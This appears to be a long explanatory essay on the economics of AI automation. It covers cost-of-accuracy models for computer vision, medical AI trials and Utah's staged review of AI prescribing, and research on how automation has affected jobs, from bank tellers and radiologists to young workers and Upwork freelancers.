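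### Choosing how accurate a system to buy

Li and colleagues model automation as a decision about how much of a task to automate. They divide each task into a part that AI could do in principle and a part that it can't. In slightly simplified notation, a firm that uses AI pays:

total cost = [*δ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *δ*)] × *W* + *κ*

*W* is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, and *δ* is the share of the work that AI could do in principle. *r* is the share of that part that the firm's chosen system takes over, and *κ* is the cost of building and running the system. The expression before the final plus sign is what the firm still pays for labor. A more accurate system raises both *r* and *κ*, so the firm saves more on labor but pays more for the AI.

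Suppose a factory pays its inspectors $1 million a year, and 60 percent of their work consists of looking for defects. With some invented prices for the system, the yearly costs are:

| System | Share of visual work saved | Remaining labor | Cost of system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Basic | 80% | $520,000 | $100,000 | $620,000 |
| Better | 91% | $454,000 | $140,000 | $594,000 |
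| As accurate as the inspectors | 100% | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |

The factory should buy the better system and keep people for the last 9 percent of the visual work. Automating that as well would save $54,000 in wages but cost another $260,000.

Even the most accurate system leaves $400,000 in wages to pay, because the inspectors also do work that doesn't depend on sight. Li and colleagues call a task fully automated when AI does all of the visual part, even if people still do the rest of the task and the rest of the job.

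### How accuracy turns into saved labor

To estimate *r*, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal that is equally likely to belong to any of 500 species. If each yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, the zoologist needs about nine questions. If an AI system narrows the list to five equally likely species, a little over two questions remain, so the system has removed about 74 percent of the uncertainty.

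The system can take over the visual work completely if it leaves as little uncertainty as a typical worker does. It doesn't have to be perfect, because workers make mistakes too.

Psychologists have found that people take longer to choose as their uncertainty about the options grows, which gives the method some support. But much of that evidence comes from quick choices and reading times. A radiologist who receives a shortlist of five diagnoses might still study the whole scan, in case the right diagnosis isn't on the list. The labor saving could then be much smaller than the formula implies.

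### Why the last few percent cost so much

AI systems usually improve predictably with more training data, a larger model and longer training, but each increase helps less than the one before. Li and colleagues estimated this pattern for image recognition by training a model under 80 combinations of data, model size and task difficulty. These are their results for two sizes of system:

| | Smaller system | Larger system |
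|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Model size, in parameters | 250,000 | 5 million |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Visual work saved, two categories | 80% | 91% |
| Visual work saved, 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

The computing power needed for training depends on the size of the model times the number of training steps, so the larger system needs 100 times as much to train and about 20 times as much each time somebody uses it. On a simple task, such as deciding whether a part is defective, the larger system saves only another 11 percent of the visual work. Doubling the data, the model size and the training steps again would add less than 2.5 percentage points.

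The same upgrade adds 40 points on the harder task because the smaller system did it so poorly. The rising cost of accuracy is therefore mostly a problem for systems that already perform well.

These models are tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues say that very large ones would easily automate reasonably complex tasks in full, but a firm has to consider who would pay to build such a model.

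### What is worth automating for a single firm?

Li and colleagues applied the model to the 420 computer-vision tasks they had identified in O*NET. In a survey, they asked how often workers make mistakes on these tasks and how often someone guessing blindfolded would be wrong. Each task averaged about ten responses. They then used GPT-4o to estimate how many visual decisions each task involves, and five researchers checked the estimates.

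Li and colleagues call their respondents domain experts, but they recruited them through an online survey platform and required only two years of work experience and familiarity with the occupation. Some of the error rates could therefore be far off, and the model's standard for a good enough system depends on them.

If every firm has to develop its own systems, only 10.8 percent of visual work, measured by pay, is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. For the other 89.2 percent, a single firm's labor savings are too small to repay the cost of development.

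More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing because they are too small to benefit, and the savings come from a few very large employers. A hospital chain can spread the cost of a system over millions of scans a year, while a small clinic would have to recover the same cost from a few thousand.

### What happens when firms share a system?

Sharing systems across firms makes much more of the work worth automating. If one supplier develops each system for a whole industry group, 96.7 percent of the pay for visual work becomes worth automating. If one supplier serves the entire economy, the figure is 99.6 percent, including 95.8 percentage points from full automation.

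The inspection example shows why. If ten identical factories split the cost of each system equally, the better system costs each of them $14,000 and the most accurate one $40,000. The totals are then $468,000 and $440,000, so every factory should choose the most accurate system. (This ignores running costs, which don't fall when more firms use the system.)

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, but their estimates support this mainly for firms that build systems for their own use. They treat sharing systems across the whole economy as an upper limit and sharing within an industry as more realistic in the near term. Even with sharing only within an industry group, the systems that partly automate a task do 93.4 percent of its visual work on average.

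Language models are already shared in this way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay for the training, and their customers pay for each use, which in GDPval cost a tiny fraction of what the expert's time cost. So while the cost of accuracy is a good explanation for why few firms build their own image-recognition systems, it is a much weaker one for why a firm that rents a general model still keeps people on the task.

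Full automation of visual work would also leave most jobs in place. Li and colleagues estimate that if each industry group shared its systems, about 24 percent of airport security screeners' work would be automated, the highest rate of any occupation. For zoologists the figure is about 6 percent, all of it partial, because they have to tell so many species apart. Across the economy, less than 4 percent of pay goes to visual work that is worth automating.

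### What the estimates leave out

Those figures cover only computer vision, so they are far too low as an estimate for AI as a whole. Li and colleagues argue that the same logic applies to language models but haven't estimated how much language work would be worth automating.

They also hold wages, the price of computing, the tasks in each job and the amount of work fixed. But a firm that can inspect products more cheaply may inspect more of them. Workers who lose tasks may accept lower pay, which would make further automation less attractive, and new tasks could also appear.

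In the economic model, saved labor is the only benefit of automation, so a system that is more accurate than a person is worth no more than one that matches a person. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that better systems cost more, so replacing people with an equally good system becomes worthwhile before a firm can afford a better one. That is reasonable for a firm that develops its own system. But a firm that rents an AI model gets whatever accuracy the developer has reached, and may get better-than-human work without paying extra. If so, the economic model understates how attractive automation is.

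The model also omits the cost of changing how everybody else works, and this omission has the opposite effect. The fixed cost in the model mainly covers the engineers who develop and maintain the system.

### The cost of reorganizing work

Suppose removing people from the visual work completely would cost each of the ten factories another $50,000 a year for new procedures, insurance and emergency backup, while using AI as an aid would add no cost. The most accurate system would then cost $490,000 in total, while the better one would still cost $468,000. Partial automation is cheapest again, even though accuracy has become very cheap.

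An AI tool that helps with one task can often fit into the existing workday. A doctor can use an AI scribe without changing the appointment schedule or anyone else's duties. To remove a person from the work, a firm usually has to decide who will handle exceptions, which records the system needs, and what happens when it fails. It may also have to find the person something else to do.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the resulting pattern in 2021 as a productivity J-curve. As Li and colleagues summarize it, productivity rises only after firms have made costly investments in their organization and other intangible assets. Measured productivity can fall at first because staff spend time on retraining and new procedures rather than on producing goods or services.

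For example, a firm might assign 10 percent of its staff to reorganization for two years, which lowers its output by 10 percent. If output then rises to 15 percent above its original level, the firm recovers the lost output about 16 months later. Someone who measured its productivity at the end of the second year would think the investment had failed.

Firms can also use the J-curve to excuse a technology that doesn't work, because disappointing results look the same at first whether or not gains will follow. A firm can reduce this uncertainty by testing the new arrangement in one office and measuring the whole process, including the time spent on exceptions.

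A shortage of people who know how to use AI can slow adoption further. Agrawal and colleagues model an economy in which using AI takes specialized expertise, and they find that improvements in AI raise productivity more when more workers have that expertise. Training could therefore speed up adoption even if AI models did not improve.

### High scores and cautious adoption in medicine

An AI system can beat doctors on a difficult test and still be far from replacing them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis.

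Microsoft tested its diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, on simulations of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, it reached the right diagnosis in 83 percent of them, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet and 22 percent for physicians who couldn't. On cases from emergency departments, it scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

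The journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement in diagnostic accuracy came from better general models rather than from Microsoft's way of coordinating them, with the best results coming with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This supports the point about shared systems, since a hospital can get much of this accuracy without paying to develop it.

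The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone. Cases like these normally go to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft didn't test. But the gap is also large on emergency cases, so the difficulty of the journal's cases can't fully explain it.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Medical software has failed in hospitals after doing well in tests. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It was much simpler than MAI-DxO,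 so its failure is weak evidence of how accurate the new system will be, but it is a good reason to test any system on real patients. Microsoft has arranged such a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

#### How Utah is loosening review

Utah's acne pilot gives AI more authority over a much easier medical decision. Adults use an app from Nolla Health that can prescribe creams and other topical treatments without an office visit. The AI chooses from preapproved treatments using facial images and structured clinical data. It can't prescribe oral medication or treat severe acne.

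ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review.

| Stage | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Next stage, 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions every day, after the AI has issued them |
| Final stage | Reviews a sample of prescriptions every week |

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, a clinician might disagree with up to 20 of the 500 prescriptions in the middle stage, and would discover the problem only after patients had received them. Doctors also disagree with each other, so not all of those prescriptions would be mistakes. The delay will rarely matter for a mild skin cream, which is presumably one reason to start with acne.

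The stages also make sense statistically. If the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent, but if none appear among the first 600, it is probably below 0.5 percent. Loosening review in steps lets the state limit harm while it collects evidence, although 600 patients are too few to reveal a danger that affects one person in 10,000.

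Doctors' review has a large effect on the company's costs. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), which pays for about two minutes of a doctor's time if that time costs $150 an hour. The company could probably afford a quick look at each new prescription, but a thorough review of every case would use up most of its revenue. Cheap AI prescribing therefore depends on reaching the final stage.

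### Who answers for the result?

A firm may keep a person involved, even one who rarely improves the outcome, because somebody has to be responsible for it, and a model has no license to lose or money to pay damages. When a doctor signs a prescription, the patient knows whom to blame for a mistake, and the state can take away the doctor's license.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla's terms of service can't exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement relaxes certain state rules for 12 months, covers only the services in the company's proposal and isn't a state endorsement.

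This arrangement lets the company remove the doctor from individual decisions, but the company still has to pay for mistakes. At $4.99 a month, a customer brings in about $60 a year, so a single successful claim for $300,000 would take a year's revenue from about 5,000 customers. Such a company has good reason to avoid treatments that could seriously hurt somebody, even if its AI chooses them more accurately than most doctors do.

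An agreement with one state also leaves some legal questions open. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the service is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration, and whether an AI tool can legally issue a first prescription. To offer the service nationally, a company would need answers to both questions and permission in other states.

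Licensing rules can protect professionals from competition as well as protect patients. Requiring a doctor's approval is easiest to justify when doctors catch the AI's serious errors. If hardly any turn up in the Utah reviews, the main remaining reason for requiring approval would be accountability, which insurance and company liability might provide more cheaply.

### Does organizational change set the pace?

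Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the models' capabilities will. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But a hospital that receives a better model still has to decide who may use it and what to do when it disagrees with a doctor.

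The main medical example is drug development. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as permanent. They criticize people who identify a bottleneck and stop there, and ask whether simulated testing or better regulation could speed up trials. They also object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake, citing as examples bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

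The main reply is that customers don't have to wait for existing firms to reorganize. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reviews both sides. Brittle systems, invented answers and the difficulty of managing change slow adoption, but competition from businesses designed around AI could force older firms to move faster. Top lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, so a cheaper rival has a lot to gain.

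Change can spread through an industry much faster than the typical firm changes. Suppose an established law firm needs five years to reorganize its contract reviews around AI, while a new firm, with no old procedures to replace or staff to retrain, can offer equally good reviews at half the price within a year. Once the new firm starts taking clients, the established firm may have to give up its five-year plan or shrink.

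This is a strong argument against assuming that old firms will determine how fast automation spreads, but it applies better to some delays than to others. A new firm can avoid the cost of reorganizing, but it still has to win customers' trust, pay for its mistakes and obey the law. High fees attract new firms, but they also give professionals a strong motive to defend the rules that keep cheaper rivals out.

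Nolla, for example, built its service around AI, so it didn't have to persuade a dermatology practice to change its habits. But it needed an agreement with Utah before it could prescribe, and it needed physicians to review the results. The agreement covers only a short list of acne treatments in that state, and it expires in October 2027 unless Utah extends it. An AI bookkeeping company would face few such barriers and could grow as fast as it found customers.

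## What has happened to jobs whose tasks were automated?

When automation makes part of a job cheaper, the number of people in that job can rise or fall, depending largely on how much more customers buy at the lower price. Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, cutting the price by 1 percent raises sales by about 2 percent.

Suppose labor is the only cost of a service. Automation removes 30 percent of the hours that each unit takes, and competition brings the price down by the same 30 percent. Each unit now needs 0.7 times as much labor, but customers buy more units. Compared with its old level, employment becomes:

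employment = 0.7 to the power (1 − elasticity)

| Elasticity | Units sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

An elasticity of 1 keeps employment steady only when labor is the whole cost. If labor is half the cost, the same saving in hours cuts the price by just 15 percent. Employment then falls to 0.82 of its old level at an elasticity of 1 and to 0.97 at an elasticity of 2, and it holds steady at an elasticity of about 2.2. A firm that pays for expensive machines or keeps the savings as profit cuts its price even less.

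OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which sorts 921 American occupations by how AI might change them, points out that lower costs can raise demand enough for employment to grow. OpenAI has an interest in that outcome, but it is mathematically possible. Whether it happens in a particular job depends on how much demand responds to lower costs, which can't be determined from the arithmetic alone.

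Economists' own work illustrates this uncertainty. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could handle much of the analysis of a council that had roughly 35 staff in his time, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. If ten people could do all of it, the government would have to want 3.5 times as much analysis to keep all 35 busy. Another former council economist, Casey Mulligan, built AI tools in two federal offices and said they had helped increase demand for economists.

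Elasticity can also change as a product gets cheaper. The economist James Bessen argued in *AI and Jobs* (2018) that demand in industries such as cotton cloth was very elastic at first, when most people had little of the product, and became inelastic once they had plenty. Suppose a job goes through four rounds of the 30 percent saving, with an elasticity of 2 in the first round and 0.5 in the other three. Someone who looked only at the first round would conclude that automation creates jobs, because employment rises to 1.43 times its original level, but it then falls to 1.20, 1.00 and 0.84 in the next three rounds.

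### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bank tellers are the best-known example of a job that survived the automation of its main task. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), Bessen reported that the average urban branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, as cash machines took over deposits and withdrawals. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Together, these changes imply 93 percent as many urban tellers as before, so the new branches made up for most of the loss.

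The number of tellers nationwide even rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Cheaper branches were one reason, but lawmakers also relaxed limits on where banks could open branches during this period.

By the early 2020s only about 350,000 tellers were left. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but customers had started to bank online and on their phones, and banks closed branches. The demand formula doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that people still want the same service and that only the amount they buy changes. The change in how people banked turned out to be a bigger threat to tellers than machines that did more of their tasks.

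### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review reports that ten years later, radiologists are in higher demand than before. The profession has a persistent shortage, and some hospitals and imaging centers have backlogs of more than a month.

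Hinton's prediction was much more accurate about the technology than about radiologists' jobs. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. These products flag urgent scans, measure organs, find possible tumors and help draft reports.

If radiologists spend 30 percent of their time looking at images, as Garicano says, software that did all of that work would create the same 30 percent saving as in the table. Hospitals would then need 30 percent fewer radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same. But that number is growing, partly because an aging population needs more scans.

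Radiology is a weak test of the demand argument because aging would have raised the demand for scans even if AI had never affected their price. The case is good evidence that a profession can grow for ten years alongside useful software, but it provides little evidence that the software caused the growth or that radiologists would do equally well if demand were flat.

### How often does automation eliminate an occupation?

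Automation has very rarely eliminated a whole occupation, according to the longest count available. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), Bessen checked which of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census had since disappeared. He attributed only one disappearance mainly to automation, that of elevator operators. Others disappeared because they lost their customers, as boardinghouse keepers did, or because people stopped using the technology they worked with, as happened to telegraph operators.

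Many of the surviving occupations changed a great deal. Freund and Mann cite Bessen's earlier research on weavers, who kept working in large numbers after the power loom arrived but spent more of their time fixing mechanical problems and tending several looms at once.

However, Bessen counts an occupation as automated only if machines took over its work and it disappeared entirely. Tellers still count as a surviving occupation, although more than a third of their jobs disappeared after 2010, and so would an occupation that lost 95 percent of its workers. The count also excludes occupations such as telegraph operator, whose work became unnecessary rather than being taken over by a machine, though the distinction makes little difference to the workers. Bessen's result is good evidence that machines have seldom taken over every task in an occupation, but much weaker evidence about how many people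 lost their jobs. It also covers only the machines of 1950 to 2010, none of which could write a report or a computer program.

### Does automation take the easy tasks or the hard ones?

Employment and pay depend on both demand and how many people are able to do the work, and automation can change both. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect depends on whether machines take over a job's expert tasks or its inexpert ones.

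They reason from the fact that people can do jobs that need less expertise than they have, but not jobs that need more. An air traffic controller, for example, could do a crossing guard's job, but not the reverse. If automation removes the tasks that anyone can do, only people with the scarcer skills can do what remains, so pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, many more people qualify for the job, so pay falls and employment rises.

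| | Tasks removed | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreaders | Inexpert, such as placing the proof and the copy side by side | Rose | Fell |
| Taxi drivers | Expert, such as knowing the best routes | Stagnated | Rose 249% from 2000 to 2020 |

Both examples come from Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), an account of a talk by Autor. To test the idea, he tracked which tasks entered and left job descriptions between 1977 and 2018. He measured how much expertise each task required by the rarity of the words describing it, since specialists tend to have their own vocabulary. A language model also sorted the tasks by type. About 64.5 percent of the removed tasks were routine, while 75.6 percent of the added ones were abstract, meaning they required reasoning, creativity or dealing with people.

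Losing routine tasks raised pay in some occupations and lowered it in others, depending on whether those tasks were the skilled part of the job. Proofreaders lost the chore of checking copy against proof but kept their skilled work. In other occupations, the routine tasks were the ones that required skill, and a newcomer could do the work that remained. Exposure scores, which measure how much of a job could be automated, don't distinguish between these cases.

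The changes in these two occupations are easier to explain than they would have been to predict. Besides replacing drivers' knowledge of the streets, ride-hailing apps made rides easier to order and got around limits on the number of taxis, so expertise probably accounts for only part of the 249 percent. Newspapers shrank, which would have reduced the number of proofreaders anyway. The pattern across many occupations is stronger evidence than either example.

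Autor's data end before ChatGPT, and he doesn't claim to know which kind of task AI will remove. A model that transcribes notes relieves a doctor of a task that requires little expertise. A model that diagnoses could let nurse practitioners do work that now requires a doctor, which would help nurse practitioners and many patients but not doctors' pay.

### Who gains when the mix of tasks changes?

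In Freund and Mann's model, automation favors workers who are good at the tasks that remain. They also estimated who would gain and who would lose. They grouped O*NET's tasks into 38 types and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each type. Workers spend more than half their time on a single type in only 2 percent of occupations.

The researchers then had to estimate how good people are at each type of task. No survey measures this directly, so they inferred it from wages and job choices in a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. Suppose software engineers only write code, while economists write both code and papers. If someone has worked in both jobs, their pay as an engineer shows their coding skill, and the difference between their pay in the two jobs gives an estimate of how well they write papers.

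In the main scenario, AI completely takes over processing and analyzing records, the type of task most exposed to language models. Average pay rises in the most affected occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people who worked in them beforehand lose on average. This is possible because different people end up doing the job.

Here is an invented example with ten clerks, half of whom are best at records and half at dealing with customers.

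| Group | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|
| Five clerks best at records, who leave for other work | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Five clerks best with customers, who stay | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| Five newcomers, also good with customers | $42,000 in other jobs | $50,000 |

The average clerk earned $45,000 before automation and earns $49,000 after it, about 9 percent more. The ten original clerks now average $44,000, about 2 percent less than before. Data on the occupation would show that pay rose, even though a study that followed the original clerks would find that theirs fell.

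Newcomers gain the most in Freund and Mann's projections, because weak record-keeping skills no longer keep them out. The people who lose the most are those who chose the job because they were good at the task AI now does. McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, adds that such skills often take years of education or experience to acquire. Freund finds some hope in this because people who picked these jobs may be good at learning new ones.

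Freund and Mann cite a German study of industrial robots that fits this pattern. Wages tended to rise for workers who stayed at their firms after robots arrived and to fall for those who left.

The model makes changing jobs too easy. Only 18 percent of its workers stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63 percent in the survey. Real clerks would find it harder to leave their occupation, and newcomers would find it harder to enter, so the model's estimate of the newcomers' gains is probably too high. The model also keeps the price of each occupation's output fixed, which leaves out the demand effects described at the start of this section. Its results on who gains and who loses are more believable than its estimates of how much.

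### What happens inside firms?

A firm can cut jobs in the occupations where it uses AI and still employ more people in total. Menaka Hampole and colleagues found roughly this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), which covers 2010 to 2023. According to Freund and Mann, the paper uses CVs and job postings to estimate workers' exposure to AI at each firm over time. Most exposure scores are the same for an occupation at every firm, so they can't distinguish a firm that adopted AI from a competitor that didn't.

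Hampole and colleagues found that demand for an occupation fell when its tasks were more exposed to AI on average. Among occupations with the same average exposure, demand fell less when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could move their effort to the others. Exposed occupations shrank relative to the rest, but firms that used AI became more productive and grew. The two effects largely cancelled out, so the overall effect on employment was small.

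This design is well suited to detecting shifts between occupations inside a firm, but less suited to detecting jobs lost when a growing firm takes customers from a rival. Nearly all of the study period precedes the widespread use of language models, so the study is better evidence about earlier machine learning, such as sales-forecasting software, than about a model that can do much of an office job.

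### Are young workers losing out?

The most worrying current evidence concerns young workers in occupations exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm.

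The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* adds data up to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19 percent. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

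A gap of 19 percent means that employment among these young workers was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as that of their less exposed peers. It doesn't mean that 19 percent of them lost their jobs. If employment among those peers had grown by 5 percent, employment among these workers would have fallen by about 15 percent.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving. Reduced hiring can shrink the group quickly because about a quarter of people aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year. If everyone started at 22 and nobody quit or was dismissed, hiring 19 percent fewer people each year than before would make the group about 5 percent smaller after one year and 19 percent smaller after four.

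Several obvious explanations other than AI don't account for the gap. It remains when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for remote work and for how strongly rising interest rates affected different jobs. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, and some of the groups had started to diverge before generative AI arrived. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, although some government records show a similar pattern. The researchers present their results as early warning signs, not as estimates of AI's effect.

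Those reservations are serious, especially the earlier divergence. Still, an explanation other than AI would have to explain why the gap kept widening, why it affected young workers and not their older colleagues, and why it was concentrated where AI does the task itself. AI is probably part of the cause, but we can't tell from the data how large a part.

### Why do other studies disagree?

Evidence on unemployment partly supports the payroll study. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't leaving or losing jobs any faster.

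Slower hiring can raise unemployment noticeably even if layoffs don't increase. If 1 percent of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and 25 percent of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at about 3.8 percent. If only 20 percent find one, it settles at about 4.8 percent. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, raise the possibility that AI is slowing hiring more widely instead of raising unemployment.

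Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such effect. They used a national household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates are looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

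The payroll study measures employment in exposed occupations, whereas this one measures unemployment. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. The two results therefore conflict only if the payroll study is read as showing that AI is shutting graduates out of work.

Suppose 30 percent of recent graduates would normally go into exposed occupations, and those occupations have 19 percent fewer places for them. That affects 5.7 percent of graduates. If two-thirds of them find other work, graduate unemployment rises by 1.9 points. In a survey with 1,000 recent graduates each summer and an unemployment rate of about 8 percent, chance alone could produce a difference of more than two points between two summers. An effect large enough to matter to thousands of people could therefore go undetected.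 (These are illustrative numbers, and comparing several groups over several years makes the real test more precise.)

The restaurant manager may still be much worse off than the unemployment figures show. But if AI had already left a large share of graduates without any work, Fairlie and Wu would very likely have seen it. Their results are good evidence against a graduate jobs crisis in the summer of 2026, but weak evidence against a smaller shift into worse jobs. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work. AI might explain this, but so might a change in employers' attitudes to remote work.

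Small effects are even harder to find in data on the whole workforce. EconoTimes reports that an October 14, 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival either.

The Yale result and the 19 percent gap are compatible. If one in twelve workers in an occupation is aged 22 to 25, losing 19 percent of them reduces the occupation's employment by only 1.6 percent. A boom in demand or a bad year for one industry could easily hide a change of that size. Yale's approach can detect a large, general loss of jobs, probably quickly. It isn't designed to check whether a few groups are already doing badly, so it can't rule that out.

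### What layoff counts miss

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3 percent of the around 1.7 million people American employers usually lay off or dismiss each month.

The true number could be higher or lower. A company that overhired or lost customers may prefer to blame AI because it sounds like a more modern reason than poor planning. Another may keep quiet about AI to avoid angering its staff. A layoff can also have several causes. For example, a fall in sales may prompt a manager to try software instead of hiring replacements for half a team.

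The bigger problem with the layoff count is that it leaves out people who were never hired. If a firm used to hire 100 graduates a year and now hires 80, the count doesn't go up. The payroll and unemployment studies both suggest that most of the change has been in hiring. The count is a useful record of what companies say, but it probably misses much of AI's effect on employment, even if every company is honest.

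### Freelancing, where clients buy single tasks

If AI replaces people one task at a time, it should affect freelancers early, because their clients already buy individual tasks and can stop buying them without dismissing anyone or reorganizing an office.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. They used Eloundou's ratings to give each freelancer an exposure score, counting only tasks exposed to a chatbot without other software. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. They then compared how the number of contracts changed in more and less exposed categories after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

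Contracts in the most exposed category fell by about 7.0 percent relative to a category with no exposure. In the last four quarters of the data, the gap was 9.6 percent. Most freelancers do work that is much less exposed than translation. For someone with the sample's average exposure score of 0.25, the same estimates imply a loss of about 2 percent over the whole period and 3 percent in the last four quarters.

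That seems small for a market in which clients can so easily switch to a machine, but the sample may miss the worst effects. Siddiq and Zhang could see only profiles that were still searchable in March 2026, so the sample excludes freelancers who gave up and closed their accounts. It also includes only people who had won a contract in 2022. These freelancers were already established, while the workers who fell behind in the payroll study were young and inexperienced. The comparison also can't detect a decline that hit every category equally.

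#### Are skills worth less on Upwork?

AI also seems to have changed how clients choose between freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang used freelancers' profiles to predict how many contracts each would win, then measured how much each part of the profile contributed to the prediction. In the category most exposed to AI, the combined contribution of reputation, credentials and self-description fell by 7.8 percent compared with an unexposed category, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent.

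The first of these figures is less informative than it looks. The contributions are defined to add up to predicted demand, so some of them had to fall when demand fell. The change in price's contribution is more informative because it rose while the total fell. Demand also moved toward cheaper freelancers, and those with strong profiles lost some of their advantage over the rest.

Siddiq and Zhang's explanation is that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, so clients expect similar work from everyone and choose the cheaper offer. This resembles Autor and Thompson's case in which machines take over the expert tasks. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that pay then falls but more people enter the occupation. Siddiq and Zhang's sample excludes everyone who arrived after 2022, so it can't show whether more people entered, and some of the contracts that established freelancers lost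 may have gone to newcomers.

#### Bigger projects, but not much better pay

OpenAI and Upwork's finding that AI-related projects are larger is more encouraging. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports the figures. Fixed-price projects related to AI had budgets about 52 percent larger than others posted in the same month for the same type of service. Hourly contracts related to AI involved about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, but clients advertised hourly rates only 1.5 percent higher for them.

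Much of the larger budget may therefore pay for more work. For example, a $1,000 project that takes 40 hours pays $25 an hour, while a $1,520 project that takes 41 percent longer pays about $27. This comparison is rough because the budgets and hours come from different sets of contracts.

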